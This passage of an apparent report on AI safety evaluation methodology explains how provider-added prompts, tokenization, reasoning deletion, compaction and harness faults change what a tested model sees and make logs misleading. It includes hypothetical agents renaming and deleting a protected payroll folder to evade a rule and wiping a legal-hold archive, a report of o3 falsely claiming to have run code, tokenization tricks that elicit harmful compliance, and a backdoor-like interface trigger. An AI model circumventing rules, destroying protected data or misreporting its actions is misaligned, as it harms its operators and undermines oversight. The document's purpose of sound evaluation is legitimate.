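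Most of the evidence on drift comes from training, not testing. In reinforcement learning, software makes the tokens a model produced more or less likely, depending on how well the answer scored. If the software encodes the text again first, it may reward or penalise tokens the model never chose. Dong and Qin found that splitting about one token in 25 changed a training step a little over half as much as replacing the whole batch of answers, but natural drift affected at most one token in 1,250 in their sample. A safety test does not update the model, so drift matters there only if the model responds differently to the same text in different tokens.

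A single change in tokenization usually makes little difference. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split one token at a time at 526 positions in twenty sentences and measured the probability OLMo-2-7B assigned to a fixed continuation. The median change was 0.11 nats, a logarithmic unit, which makes the continuation about 10 percent less likely. About 39 percent of the splits made it more likely. The largest change was 4.02 nats, enough to make the continuation about 56 times less likely. Most instances of drift should therefore be harmless, but a rare one could change a close decision, and reading the text would not show which one.

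Models keep most of their performance under much heavier changes to tokenization. Zheng and colleagues split the entire input into tokens at random and tested three models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B 73.1 percent. Natural drift changes far fewer tokens, so it should affect average scores much less. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) cautions against applying such results to every language.

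Averages can be similar even when answers to individual questions differ. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports that a model produced different lines of reasoning and different answers when the same maths or programming prompt was split into different tokens. This happened even though the model always chose its most likely next token, which removed the usual randomness. Wolf and colleagues report that splitting a harmful request into unusual tokens may also lead models to comply when they would normally refuse.

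These experiments replaced standard splits with unusual ones. In an ordinary conversation, drift does the opposite, because encoding the model's words again restores the standard split, the form most common in training. The results therefore apply more directly to servers that keep the original tokens and to replays that start in the middle of an answer. None of these studies measured how often natural drift changes a refusal or a decision to break a rule in a multi-turn safety test.

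## System prompts and settings added by the provider

Someone who runs an open model can read its chat template and save its token IDs, but an evaluator who uses a model through an API from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI can't see what happens to the input after the harness sends the request. The provider applies its own template and may also add instructions, the current date or default settings. The companies document some of these additions. To find out about the others, outsiders have to question the model or compare its answers, which gives weaker evidence.

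### What Anthropic and xAI document

Anthropic describes its additions in the most detail. Its *Define tools* explains that when a request contains tools, the service builds a special system prompt. This prompt begins "In this environment you have access to a set of tools", followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the evaluator's own system prompt and a part on tool configuration. In the file-server test, the rule about the payroll folder would therefore reach Claude near the end of a longer text. Anthropic publishes the outline with placeholders for the formatting instructions and the tool configuration, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the whole prompt from it.

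Anthropic's ready-made tools can add far more text. A developer lets Claude operate a desktop computer by putting one short entry in the request. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, this entry adds about 4,500 input tokens, which cover the definitions of 17 tools and a system prompt. Near the start of that prompt, Claude reads that it has "access to a sandboxed computing environment", meaning a computer closed off from the outside world. Evaluators need to know about this sentence if they want to test how Claude treats a machine it believes is real. In the incidents of July 2026, the models' beliefs about their surroundings were central to how Anthropic judged them.

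The memory tool, which lets Claude keep notes in files between conversations, also comes with an instruction, which Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives in full. It starts "IMPORTANT: ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE" and includes a warning that the context window might be reset at any moment. A reader who doesn't know about this instruction could mistake the agent's constant note-taking for a habit of its own. The tool's built-in description also describes the "create" command as one that "creates or overwrites" a file, although Anthropic recommends that developers return an error if the file already exists. An agent that tries to create a file over an existing one may therefore look careless with data when it is only using the command as described.

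Evaluators often ask for answers in JSON so that a program can grade them. Using Anthropic's feature for this changes the instructions of the model under test, because Claude receives an additional system prompt about the expected format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* mentions this prompt but does not give its wording.

Providers sometimes add text during a run. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a token countdown that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive. The service gives these models their total number of tokens at the start, and after each tool call it adds a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, but old transcripts remain in use. If the model appears to rush towards the end of a transcript, the countdown may be why.

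With the desktop tools, Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that scan screenshots and other results for prompt injections, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. When a classifier finds one, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off. If they are on, a test of resistance to prompt injections measures the model and the classifiers together, and the transcript may not show which of them prevented the harm.

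The provider can write the beginning of the model's answer. If a developer requires Claude to use a tool, the service starts the answer with the opening of a tool call. Anthropic warns that the model then gives no explanation first, even if the developer asks for one. In the file-server test, Claude could not object in words before its first command, so a reader might wrongly conclude that it had no objection. Several newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject requests that force a tool, but Opus 5 still accepts them.

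xAI discloses much less. Some developers notice that xAI charges them for more input tokens than its own tokenizer counts. In answer to this, xAI's *Billing* explains that the service adds "pre-defined tokens" to help it process the request. These could be ordinary markers between messages, or they could include instructions. The explanation fits both.

### What users have found out about OpenAI and Google

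OpenAI's (2024) specification of how models should behave defined a "platform" role for "messages added by OpenAI", which rank above the developer's instructions. After getting strange answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, a developer started a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*. In the thread's example, the only message was a system message with the word "Hello!". The model replied "Yes, that's correct!" and talked about its training data. When the developer asked it to repeat its input, it produced the sentence "You are trained on data up to October 2023." An OpenAI employee then confirmed that the company appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system messages.

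Similar experiments indicate that GPT-5 also receives a hidden system prompt. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison sent the model only the words "current date" through the API, and it replied with the correct date (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*). A model cannot know today's date from its training, so the date must have been in the input. When Willison added the system prompt "speak french", the model still gave the date, but in French, which shows that a developer's prompt does not replace the hidden one.

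The rest of GPT-5's hidden text is less certain. Willison shared a version that another user had extracted from the model, but he could not confirm it. It sets the level of detail at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 and contains the unexplained line "Juice: 64". In *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on the company's forum, a developer quotes a version that also includes a knowledge cutoff and advice against heavy formatting. Models sometimes invent text when someone asks for their instructions, and one poster may have seen the other's version. Still, OpenAI's published format for gpt-oss also places a cutoff and a date near the start, and extraction had revealed a real addition in the case of GPT-4o mini.

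A date added by the provider can be enough to disturb a test. Andon Labs, a company that has models run simulated businesses, sets its simulations in the future. In Lukas Petersson's *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, GPT-5 mini notices "a conflict" between the simulation's date, 10 August 2026, and its own system date, 17 September 2025. It then questions other details and remarks that "the simulation seems simplified". Petersson objects that models may behave differently when they know they are in a simulation. The published excerpts show the model becoming suspicious, but not whether it then ran the business differently. The log contains only the simulated date, so a reader might think the model made up the other one.

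In the discussion of *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, someone suggested inserting the real date into the simulation before each run. Andon Labs had considered this, but models tested later would then face a different test from those tested earlier.

Another evaluator had the same problem with an appointment-scheduling agent that needed a fixed date. In February 2026, this evaluator told four models to behave as though it were 6 February and asked them for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models answered 6 February, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* quotes GPT-5 mini's notes, which cite a conflict between a developer instruction and the system message. The evaluator had written that instruction as a system prompt, so it apparently reached the model with a lower rank, as happens with gpt-oss. The test used one question per model,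 but it shows that two models from the same company can resolve the conflict differently.

A hidden date can also change during a test. According to *TO OPENAI*, this invalidates cached prompts every midnight UTC. If the service updates the date between calls, an agent that works past midnight has one system message before midnight and another after.

Someone else in the February thread posted a longer text, apparently from GPT-5.2. It includes an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" unless the developer or user says otherwise. OpenAI did not confirm the text in the thread. If it is accurate, a test of whether the model flatters its users partly measures how well the model follows this instruction, and the result may not apply to a product that uses the same model with a different system prompt.

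The evidence about Google comes from a single user's report on the Gemini 2.5 models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud service. While trying to make a model reveal the user's own system prompt, the user found extra rules for writing JSON at the end of it. According to *Bug in autoappended instruction in system prompt when using structured output*, these rules appear when a developer requests a fixed output format. One rule forbids control characters such as line breaks "at any places", and the user suspected it was why translations were coming back without any formatting. This is plausible, but the report doesn't compare outputs with and without the rule.

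### One model, two interfaces

Two requests with the same wording can also produce different behaviour if they go through different interfaces. OpenAI offers most of its models through both the older Chat Completions API and the newer Responses API. Soon after the Responses API appeared, a group of safety researchers found that the choice of API could change a model's behaviour, which they reported in *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*.

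The researchers had fine-tuned a model, training it further on their own examples, to write ungrammatical text. When they tried it in OpenAI's playground, a web page for testing models, the training seemed to have failed because the playground had switched to the Responses API by default. The model made grammatical errors in only 10 percent of its answers through that interface, compared with almost 90 percent through Chat Completions. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, to 0. At this value, a model nearly always picks the most likely token, so chance is a poor explanation for so large a gap.

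The effect was weaker in their other models, which came from research on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers saw no clear difference between the interfaces in how misaligned these models were overall, but some prompts did produce different results. One model, trained to behave in a risky way, gave different answers to the same question through the two interfaces every time. An evaluator who compared only the average scores would have missed these differences.

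The researchers guess that the effect comes from how the two APIs label text. The Responses API distinguishes between `input_text` and `output_text`, while Chat Completions labels both as `text`. If OpenAI's servers turn these labels into different control tokens, a model fine-tuned in the old format may have learned to write badly only when the prompt contains the old tokens. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is in the prompt. Models fine-tuned after the release of the Responses API showed the effect too, which is consistent with the guess if, as the researchers believe, OpenAI still used the old format for fine-tuning.

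A commenter on the post reported a difference in GPT-4o mini without any fine-tuning. One prompt from a safety experiment always produced a bare `<rejected/>` tag through the Responses API, but detailed reasoning along with the tag through Chat Completions. The Responses API seemed to ignore the system prompt, though this did not happen with every prompt. If the report is right, fine-tuning in the old format cannot be the whole explanation. The two interfaces might also differ in where they place the system prompt or in their default settings.

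OpenAI gives no explanation in the discussion, and nobody there tested the guess. The researchers added that wherever they saw a difference, the trained behaviour was stronger through Chat Completions, though they had not checked all their models. They recommend that interface for fine-tuned models and suggest running safety tests through both, since it is unclear which one shows the model's real behaviour. Comparing the rendered prompts from the two interfaces would probably show whether the input differed, but OpenAI holds them.

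### When the requested setting is not the one applied

Nobody could repeat that comparison at temperature 0 on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, because these models reject the temperature setting. The other OpenAI models since GPT-5.5 reject it when the evaluator leaves the reasoning effort unset. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a guide to settings in the Inspect harness, Inspect then removes the temperature from the request and gives a warning. An evaluator who chose 0 to make a test repeatable therefore gets whatever temperature OpenAI's server uses.

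Inspect also translates settings. Its option for reasoning effort accepts seven values from "none" to "max". Providers use different scales, so Inspect converts the value for each of them. The guide's tables give these results for three models:

| Value requested in Inspect | GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Reasoning off | Lowest setting, `between_tools` | Reasoning stays on, with a warning |
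| minimal | OpenAI rejects the value | low | LOW, with a warning |
| medium | medium | medium | MEDIUM |
| xhigh | xhigh | xhigh | HIGH |
| max | max | max | HIGH |
| No value | medium, set by the server | high, set by the server | high, set by the server |

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether these models stay out of the payroll folder when they act without reasoning, and requests "none" for all three. GPT-6.1 Terra does not reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5 skips the reasoning at the start but writes short progress notes between its commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro still reasons, presumably at its default level, which is high. If Gemini then follows the rule most often, a reader who sees "none" beside all three results may call it the most cautious model, even though it also had the most opportunity to think about the rule.

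The effort levels "high", "xhigh" and "max" all send Gemini the same setting, so a researcher who sees the same behavior at all three has not tested the effect of raising the effort. Each company can also define "medium" as it likes. For Claude models from version 3.7 to 4.5, Inspect converts the effort level into a token budget, and "medium" becomes 10,000 reasoning tokens.

Saving the API request reveals these translations, but the server may make further changes. DeepSeek V4 Pro currently treats requests for low effort as high, though DeepSeek has indicated that it will change this. Grok 4.5 has no "xhigh" level, so xAI's service treats that value as "high". In both cases, the saved request contains a value that the provider did not apply. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the requested effort as an upper limit and may not reason at all if a prompt looks easy. A user in the February thread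 on OpenAI's forum claims that GPT-5.2 still does some reasoning when the developer sets effort to "none", but the claim is based on the extracted system text.

The company that hosts an open model also affects the result. For example, Groq's reasoning setting has no "none" option, so Inspect omits the setting and the default applies, which leaves reasoning on. With gpt-oss, changing the reasoning level also changes the text of the system message.

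Many evaluators don't set a reasoning effort, so the provider's default applies. These defaults differ even between versions of the same model. UK AISI lists defaults of high for Claude Opus 5 but medium for Opus 5.5, and low for Grok 4.3 but high for Grok 4.5. Anyone who compares two versions "at default settings" may therefore be changing both the model and its reasoning effort. Kimi K3, which defaults to maximum effort, would have an advantage over many other models in such a comparison if more reasoning helps with the task.

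### Why providers add text, and what evaluators answer

OpenAI has mostly explained in public why it adds text or withholds a control, and has said little about why the wording should stay secret. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an employee explained that without the added sentence, GPT-4o mini could not identify its knowledge cutoff and made more mistakes about recent events. OpenAI could have asked developers to add the sentence themselves, but many would never have read the advice. The employee said that the company normally wants to give developers "100% control over what the model sees", called the lack of documentation a "miss", and proposed a page listing all such changes. Willison was still asking for official documentation on GPT-5 in August 2025.

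In the comments on Petersson's post, a person who appears to work at OpenAI suggested adding a setting to override the date, and Andon Labs welcomed the idea. The person worried that each extra option makes the API a little more confusing for developers. They later reported that the team responsible was mostly in favour but had more urgent work. In February 2026, the evaluator with the scheduling agent was still asking for the setting.

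OpenAI does not let developers write the beginning of the model's answer because, according to the employee, this works so well that it gets around some of the safety training. Hidden instructions might also serve a safety purpose, and Petersson speculated that the date was a patch for some safety risk. Safety would be a reason to keep certain sentences secret, but hardly a reason to hide a date or a preferred level of detail.

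Not all evaluators want the added text removed. Willison would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if its exact contents were public. Ordinary applications built on the API receive the same additions, so a test without them could misrepresent how the model behaves in use. The evaluator with the scheduling agent wanted to override the date so that the test prompts would match those in the real product.

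OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises further transparency when the company significantly changes a model's behaviour, for example through system messages. However, the promise is one of its commitments for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, not for the API that evaluators use. Providers can publish the full text of what they add automatically, as Anthropic does with its memory instruction. For old transcripts, evaluators would also need earlier versions of such text and the dates when each applied.

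## Parts of the conversation the model no longer sees

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between calls. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". The earlier messages therefore have to be sent again for every new reply, and in most agent tests the scaffold sends them. By the end of a run with forty rounds of tool use, it has sent the output of the first command nearly forty times. Evaluators pay for these tokens on every call, and each model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens one call can hold. Software therefore often deletes or shortens parts of the history before sending it, such as reasoning, tool results and old screenshots.

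The log usually keeps the whole conversation, including messages the model no longer sees. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a guide to shortening histories in the Inspect harness, notes that the procedure "affects only the input that the model sees", while agents retain all messages. The full log helps show what happened in a run, but a person who reads as far as step forty has read the previous thirty-nine steps and may assume that the model could still see them too.

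### Reasoning deleted by the chat template

LMSYS explains that the chat templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete all reasoning before the last user message and keep the reasoning after it. In many agent tests, the user sends only one message, at the start, so the templates keep the model's reasoning for the whole run.

Some scaffolds move this boundary by accident. Terminus-2, which gives a model access to a terminal, sends the output of each command as a user message. Other scaffolds insert a user message such as "Parse failed" when they cannot read a reply. If the file-server model needs forty commands and the outputs arrive as tool messages, it can still see all its earlier reasoning when it writes the last command. With Terminus-2 it sees none of that reasoning, because the latest output is the last user message. If a single "Parse failed" message arrived after step thirty, the model would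 no longer see its reasoning from the first thirty steps. The transcript could show the same reasoning in all of these runs.

This can mislead a reader about a model's plans. Suppose the evaluator extends the file-server test to three turns and runs it on Qwen3. In the first turn, the model deletes some temporary files. It also writes in its reasoning that if it ever needed more space, it could rename the payroll folder and treat it as an ordinary folder. It tells the user only that the disk has space again. In the second turn, the user asks when the last backup ran. In the third turn, the user needs another twenty gigabytes, and the model renames the payroll folder and deletes it.

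Before the third turn, the template had deleted the model's plan for getting around the rule, so the model must have thought of the trick again. The log makes it look as if the model kept quiet about the plan and waited for an opportunity. The model still broke the rule, and coming up with the same trick twice may be worrying in its own way. But the log is not evidence that the model carried a hidden intention from one turn to the next, which matters a great deal in a test for scheming, where evaluators look for models that secretly pursue their own goals. The reader would need to check whether the plan survived elsewhere, such as in a file or in a comment inside a command.

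### Reasoning deleted by the provider

A provider can delete reasoning even when the harness sends it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) explains that developers could safely include reasoning from earlier turns in requests to the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, because the service would "simply discard" it. So a saved API request from that time may contain reasoning that never reached the model.

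According to OpenRouter's *ReasoningContext*, OpenAI now lets developers who use GPT-5.6 or a newer model include the reasoning from all turns, limit it to the current turn or use the model's default. Anthropic has described a service that automatically strips earlier thinking blocks, which store reasoning, from Claude's input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps earlier reasoning only in conversations with tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026).

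Inspect's `reasoning_history` setting controls how much earlier reasoning the harness sends back to the model. UK AISI lists its values as "none", "all", "last" and "auto", the default. The setting controls only what Inspect sends. With "all", Inspect could send o3's old reasoning to OpenAI, whose server would discard it, or send Qwen3's to a server whose template deletes it. An "all" in the log therefore does not prove that the model received its old reasoning, and an "auto" is even less informative.

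Deleted reasoning can leave traces in the input. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, has a setting for Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 that keeps or removes reasoning and adjusts the template to match. If the template calls for old reasoning and there is none, it adds an empty pair of thinking tags to the earlier reply. With the setting on "disabled", even the replies in an unfinished series of tool calls have empty tags. The model's input then shows it acting without reasoning, even though the log may contain paragraphs of reasoning before each command.

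### Reasoning lost by mistake

Some models have to be given their earlier reasoning again while they work. gpt-oss can call a tool in the middle of its reasoning, so OpenAI instructs providers to return the reasoning with each tool call and developers to send it back with the tool's output. But OpenAI acknowledges that providers that imitate its Chat Completions API have not agreed on a name for the field that holds the reasoning, which some call `reasoning` and others `reasoning_content`. A scaffold that checks for the wrong name can lose the reasoning without raising an error.

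*Aligning to What?*, by the Chinese company MiniMax, attributes much of the feedback about weak performance from its open model M2 to users who had accidentally discarded the model's reasoning. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company blames the Chat Completions API, which does not support sending reasoning back. It adds that many applications omit the reasoning even when they use Anthropic's API, which does support it. MiniMax has an interest in blaming other people's software for poor results, but its own measurements, described below, do show that discarding the reasoning has a large effect on some tasks.

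Missing reasoning might also lead a model to make things up. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, describes an early version of o3 that often claimed to have done things it could not have done. It had no tool for running code, but it told users that it had run Python programs, once on a laptop of its own, and it defended such claims when questioned. Transluce suggested discarded reasoning as one of several possible causes. When a user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, the model no longer has the reasoning that produced it, so it may make up a plausible account instead of admitting that it cannot know.

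OpenAI's description of how its service treated o3's reasoning supports the premise of Transluce's hypothesis, but the hypothesis remains one candidate explanation among several. Discarded reasoning cannot explain a false claim in a model's first answer, because the service had not yet removed anything. The hypothesis still matters for judging honesty. When a model misreports its earlier reasoning, the transcript looks the same whether the model is lying about reasoning it can still read or guessing about reasoning that was removed.

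### Compaction in Inspect

Long runs often fill the context window even without old reasoning. Compaction deletes or summarises parts of the earlier conversation so that the run can continue. By default, Inspect starts compaction when the input reaches 90 percent of the context window. UK AISI describes four basic methods of compaction.

| Method | What Inspect removes | What the model still receives by default |
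|---|---|---|
| Trim | Older messages | System and input messages, and 80 percent of the conversation |
| Edit | Old reasoning first, then old tool results | Reasoning from the latest assistant turn, the three latest tool results, and all tool calls |
| Summary | The conversation so far | System and input messages, and a summary |
| Native | Whatever the provider's own method removes | The provider's compressed version |

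A fifth option, "auto", uses the provider's native compaction method if there is one and a summary otherwise. UK AISI recommends it for most purposes. However, an evaluator who uses it to compare an OpenAI model with an open model is also comparing two compaction methods.

With edit compaction, a reader can blame a model for ignoring a rule that was no longer in its input. Suppose a folder called "archive" on the file server contains the notice "Legal hold. Delete nothing here before March." The model opens the notice with its fifth command and leaves the folder alone. Much later, the input reaches the limit, and Inspect clears all but the three latest tool results. The model can still see that it opened the notice, but it can no longer see its text. It then deletes the archive to free up space. A reader who scrolls up finds the notice and concludes that the model knowingly broke a legal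 hold. The model's actual mistake was deleting the archive without opening the notice again, which is much less serious.

Rules in the system prompt are safer because Inspect keeps system messages under the trim and summary methods, but they can still disappear when OpenAI's server supplies the earlier conversation. OpenAI lets developers use this stored history by sending only the newest message with the ID of the previous response. A developer message from the first request stays in the history, but text in the separate `instructions` field applies only to the request that contains it. If a harness puts the payroll rule in that field only in the first request, the model works without the rule from the second call onwards, although the log would still show it at the top.

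The summary method raises a different problem, because by default the model under test writes the summary. Under Inspect's standard prompt, the summary should cover the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and "context to preserve". The legal hold belongs under "context to preserve", but the model might leave it out, accidentally or deliberately. The evaluator can instead have another model, such as GPT-5 mini, write the summary. Part of the tested model's input then depends on what that other model judged important, and a missing rule may be the other model's mistake.

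Compaction can also add text. If the agent has Inspect's memory tool, most methods first add a warning to the model to save important information in files. After compaction, Inspect clears the saved content from the history because the files now hold it.

Readers cannot easily work out afterwards when the conversation was cut. For some providers, Inspect estimates the token count with a tokenizer made for OpenAI's models, so the estimate can be off. If it has no context window size for a model, it gives a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens, so compaction would start at 115,200 tokens. In the archive example, the verdict depends on whether the cut came before or after the deletion.

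### Compressed histories that only the provider can read

OpenAI's native compaction runs on its servers. Once the input passes a threshold, the server produces an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next call in fewer tokens. OpenAI describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. Developers can also request compaction themselves, in which case, according to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, they receive all the user messages followed by a single compaction item. In the file-server test, the request to free ten gigabytes would therefore remain word for word, but the legal notice came from a tool, so it would be kept only if the encrypted item included it.

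How compaction starts can also determine which tools the model has afterwards. If a developer adds a tool in the middle of a conversation, automatic compaction saves the tool's definition inside the encrypted item. If the developer triggers compaction with a special entry in the request, the item omits the definition and the developer must supply it again. A log that shows the definition once is therefore not enough to establish whether the model still had the tool later.

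xAI compresses even more. As xAI's *Context Compaction* explains, its service replaces the entire conversation with one item. In xAI's example, 45 messages with 12,000 tokens become a record of 800 tokens. The company says that the item preserves system prompts, attached files and earlier reasoning, but drops the detailed tool output. It also tells developers that they can safely delete the original messages. An evaluator should keep them, along with the item and the number of dropped messages that the service reports. Sending the saved item back makes it possible to repeat the next step, for as long as xAI accepts it. But the evaluator cannot read the item to find out whether the legal notice is still there, so even a complete log of this run falls short of an exact record.

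Anthropic's server can also clear old tool results or thinking blocks before the prompt reaches Claude, which leaves the rest of the history readable. A placeholder replaces each cleared result, according to *上下文編輯*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide *Context editing*. The English edition says developers do not need to update their own copy of the history. The software they use may not update it either. For example, Agno, a framework for building agents, stores its history independently of Anthropic's edits. According to Agno's documentation, figures about the edits become final at the end of each response. An evaluator would want to save these figures.

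Recent Claude models make it harder to edit a conversation's history and run it again. With Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, editing an earlier turn can invalidate the thinking blocks in every later assistant turn. For accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, Anthropic's service rejects a request that contains an invalidated block unless the developer agrees to drop it. Anthropic calls its newer rules "preserved thinking" and also applies them to older accounts when they use Fable 5.2. An outside investigator who changes an early message and replays the run may have to drop the later reasoning too, and then cannot tell which change affected the model.

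### What models do without their earlier reasoning

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of recent models. The researchers were interested in services that forward a conversation from one provider to another, which often remove all earlier reasoning because each provider has its own rules for it. They gave eight open models tasks with two to eight user turns that required correct tool calls. Each model ran three times with all its reasoning and three times without the reasoning from earlier turns. Commands, results and the current turn's reasoning always stayed. An automatic checker graded the outcome without information about the condition.

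The table shows six of these models along with the results that MiniMax (2025) published for M2. All figures are scores in percent.

| Model | Test | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | Tool calling | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Tool calling | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | Tool calling | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Tool calling | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Tool calling | 34.4 | 37.4 |
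| R1-Distill-14B | Tool calling | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | Tau², conversations with tools | 87 | 64 |
| MiniMax-M2 | BrowseComp, web research | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | SWE-bench Verified, programming | 69.4 | 67.2 |

Size does not explain the differences, since Baichuan-M2 and Qwen3-32B are equally large. Training may partly explain them. Qwen3's template removes old reasoning, so the Qwen3 models may have learned to work without it, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They removed different shares of Qwen3-32B's earlier reasoning, from none to all, and its success rate stayed between 53 and 56.5 percent.

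Results for the same model can conflict. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also tested Qwen3-8B on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark family and found that keeping the reasoning improved results by roughly 3 to 5 percent. Li and colleagues found that the model scored half a point higher without its reasoning, and their margin of error makes a loss of more than about two points from removing it unlikely. The two studies used different software and perhaps different versions of the tasks. Small samples can also mislead. In an early trial with 40 tasks, GLM-Z1-32B appeared to lose ten points without its reasoning, but on the full set the loss was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

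The effect also depends on the task. OpenAI reported an improvement of about 3 percent on SWE-bench when developers returned the reasoning between tool calls. MiniMax's first figures also show a small effect on programming, and a much larger one on Tau². But the company's later report found the largest effects in programming and in-depth research, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. In conversations without tools, keeping the reasoning may hurt performance. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tested Qwen3.8-Flash with and without its old reasoning on four dialogue tasks, one of which was persuading people to donate. With the reasoning, the model did worse on three of the tasks and slightly better on the fourth.

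Success rates can hide changes that a reader of transcripts would notice. On one task, Qwen3-8B made 6 tool calls when its reasoning was kept and 410 when it was removed, and succeeded both times. Li and colleagues also deleted only the reasoning from the first 40 percent of turns. R1-Distill-14B then repeated an identical call in 66 percent of its sessions, up from 17 percent with everything kept, and once listed the same directory 418 times. Baichuan-M2 tended to stop before finishing the task, and in one session it changed directory and then did nothing more. In a safety test, a reader might mistake this for a quiet refusal, and might mistake the 418 repeated calls for obsession or sabotage.

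*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured how often an agent breaks a rule, which is closer to the file-server test. The agent has to archive log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background job locks or unlocks a file and announces which one, but not its new state, so the agent has to work out the current state from the history. The researchers always kept the commands and announcements in the input, but varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and whether it could still read its earlier reasoning.

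Reasoning before each command mattered far more than whether the model could still read its old reasoning. In runs of eight turns, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8 percent of relevant attempts without reasoning and in at most 2.3 percent with it, and keeping the old reasoning hardly changed the rate. In runs of sixteen turns, the rate was 4.8 percent when the template removed old reasoning, as Qwen3's does by default, and 1.7 percent when the model kept it. The absolute difference is small, but an evaluator who leaves the template at its default could measure almost three times as many violations from the same model.

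Keeping old text in the input can also cause violations. Mouseli and Moayedi studied cases where the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before the background job locked it. When Qwen3-8B had to act without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes in the input and in 10 of 75 without them. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases. A reader who sees the announcement just above the command might conclude that the model ignored the lock, when the more likely cause is an outdated note several turns earlier.

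## What reaches the model from tools, files and images

Material that stays in the conversation can also change on its way to the model. Software parses each tool call, shortens long results and shrinks large images. The log may record any of these as it was before the change.

### One command around the loop

Changing a tool's definition can change the model's behaviour even if the tool works as before. For example, according to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, the `background` option of Inspect's command tool only adds advice to the tool's description, telling the model to start long jobs in the background and check on them later. It doesn't change how commands run, although its name suggests that it does. An agent that leaves processes running on a file server may seem to be securing a foothold there when it is just following this advice.

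Inspect can also replace a tool's definition with one from the model's developer. With Claude models, its text editor uses Anthropic's definition. Its desktop tool uses Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's, depending on the model. UK AISI's *Options* lists a switch for this behaviour. When it is on, two models in the same test can receive different descriptions of the same tool.

To use a tool, the model writes a call as text. In an example from LMSYS, it asks for a directory listing with `{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}`. The server converts this text into separate fields for the tool's name and arguments, and the agent software runs the command. For the next turn, the chat template converts the fields back into text with its own spacing, giving `{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"cmd": "ls"}}`. The model then reads a call with more spaces, and therefore different tokens, than the one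 it wrote. Qwen3's template also puts a line break after each message, although the model stops before writing one. These changes should rarely affect a verdict, but they are another reason a replay built from the log can start from the wrong tokens.

A call can disappear when it is converted into data, as when vLLM discarded Kimi K2's calls because of the form of their IDs. Inspect had a similar fault with Grok. If an evaluator replaced xAI's built-in code execution with a tool of the same name, xAI's service could still report the model's calls as calls to the built-in tool. Until September 2026, Inspect dropped these calls without warning, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*. A Grok model that tried to run code could therefore have looked as if it had declined to.

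Software may also help a model correct its mistakes. Gemini sometimes returns an empty reply or writes a tool call as program code. Inspect retries such a turn with a "corrective exchange", so the successful call comes after text that neither the evaluator nor the user wrote. At the start of October 2026, Inspect also began adding a hint about function calling to Gemini requests sent through LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to different providers. Two weeks later, UK AISI released a fix because the hint was making Gemini loop on tool calls. Without the changelog, a reader of those transcripts would probably have blamed the model for the repetition.

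A person or program, called an approver, may check a tool call before it runs. Until late October 2026, Inspect could convert a call's arguments one way for the approver and another way for the tool. Approvers can also change a call, and until earlier that month the log's entry for the tool did not record the new arguments. An approved command in an older log may therefore not be the command that ran.

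Finally, the result has to reach the model. Until a fix in October 2026, Inspect did not pass tool errors on to models it ran through Groq and Mistral. Suppose that in the file-server test a command to delete temporary files times out. The log shows the error, but the model never receives it and tells the user that the disk has space again. To someone reading the log, this would look like a lie.

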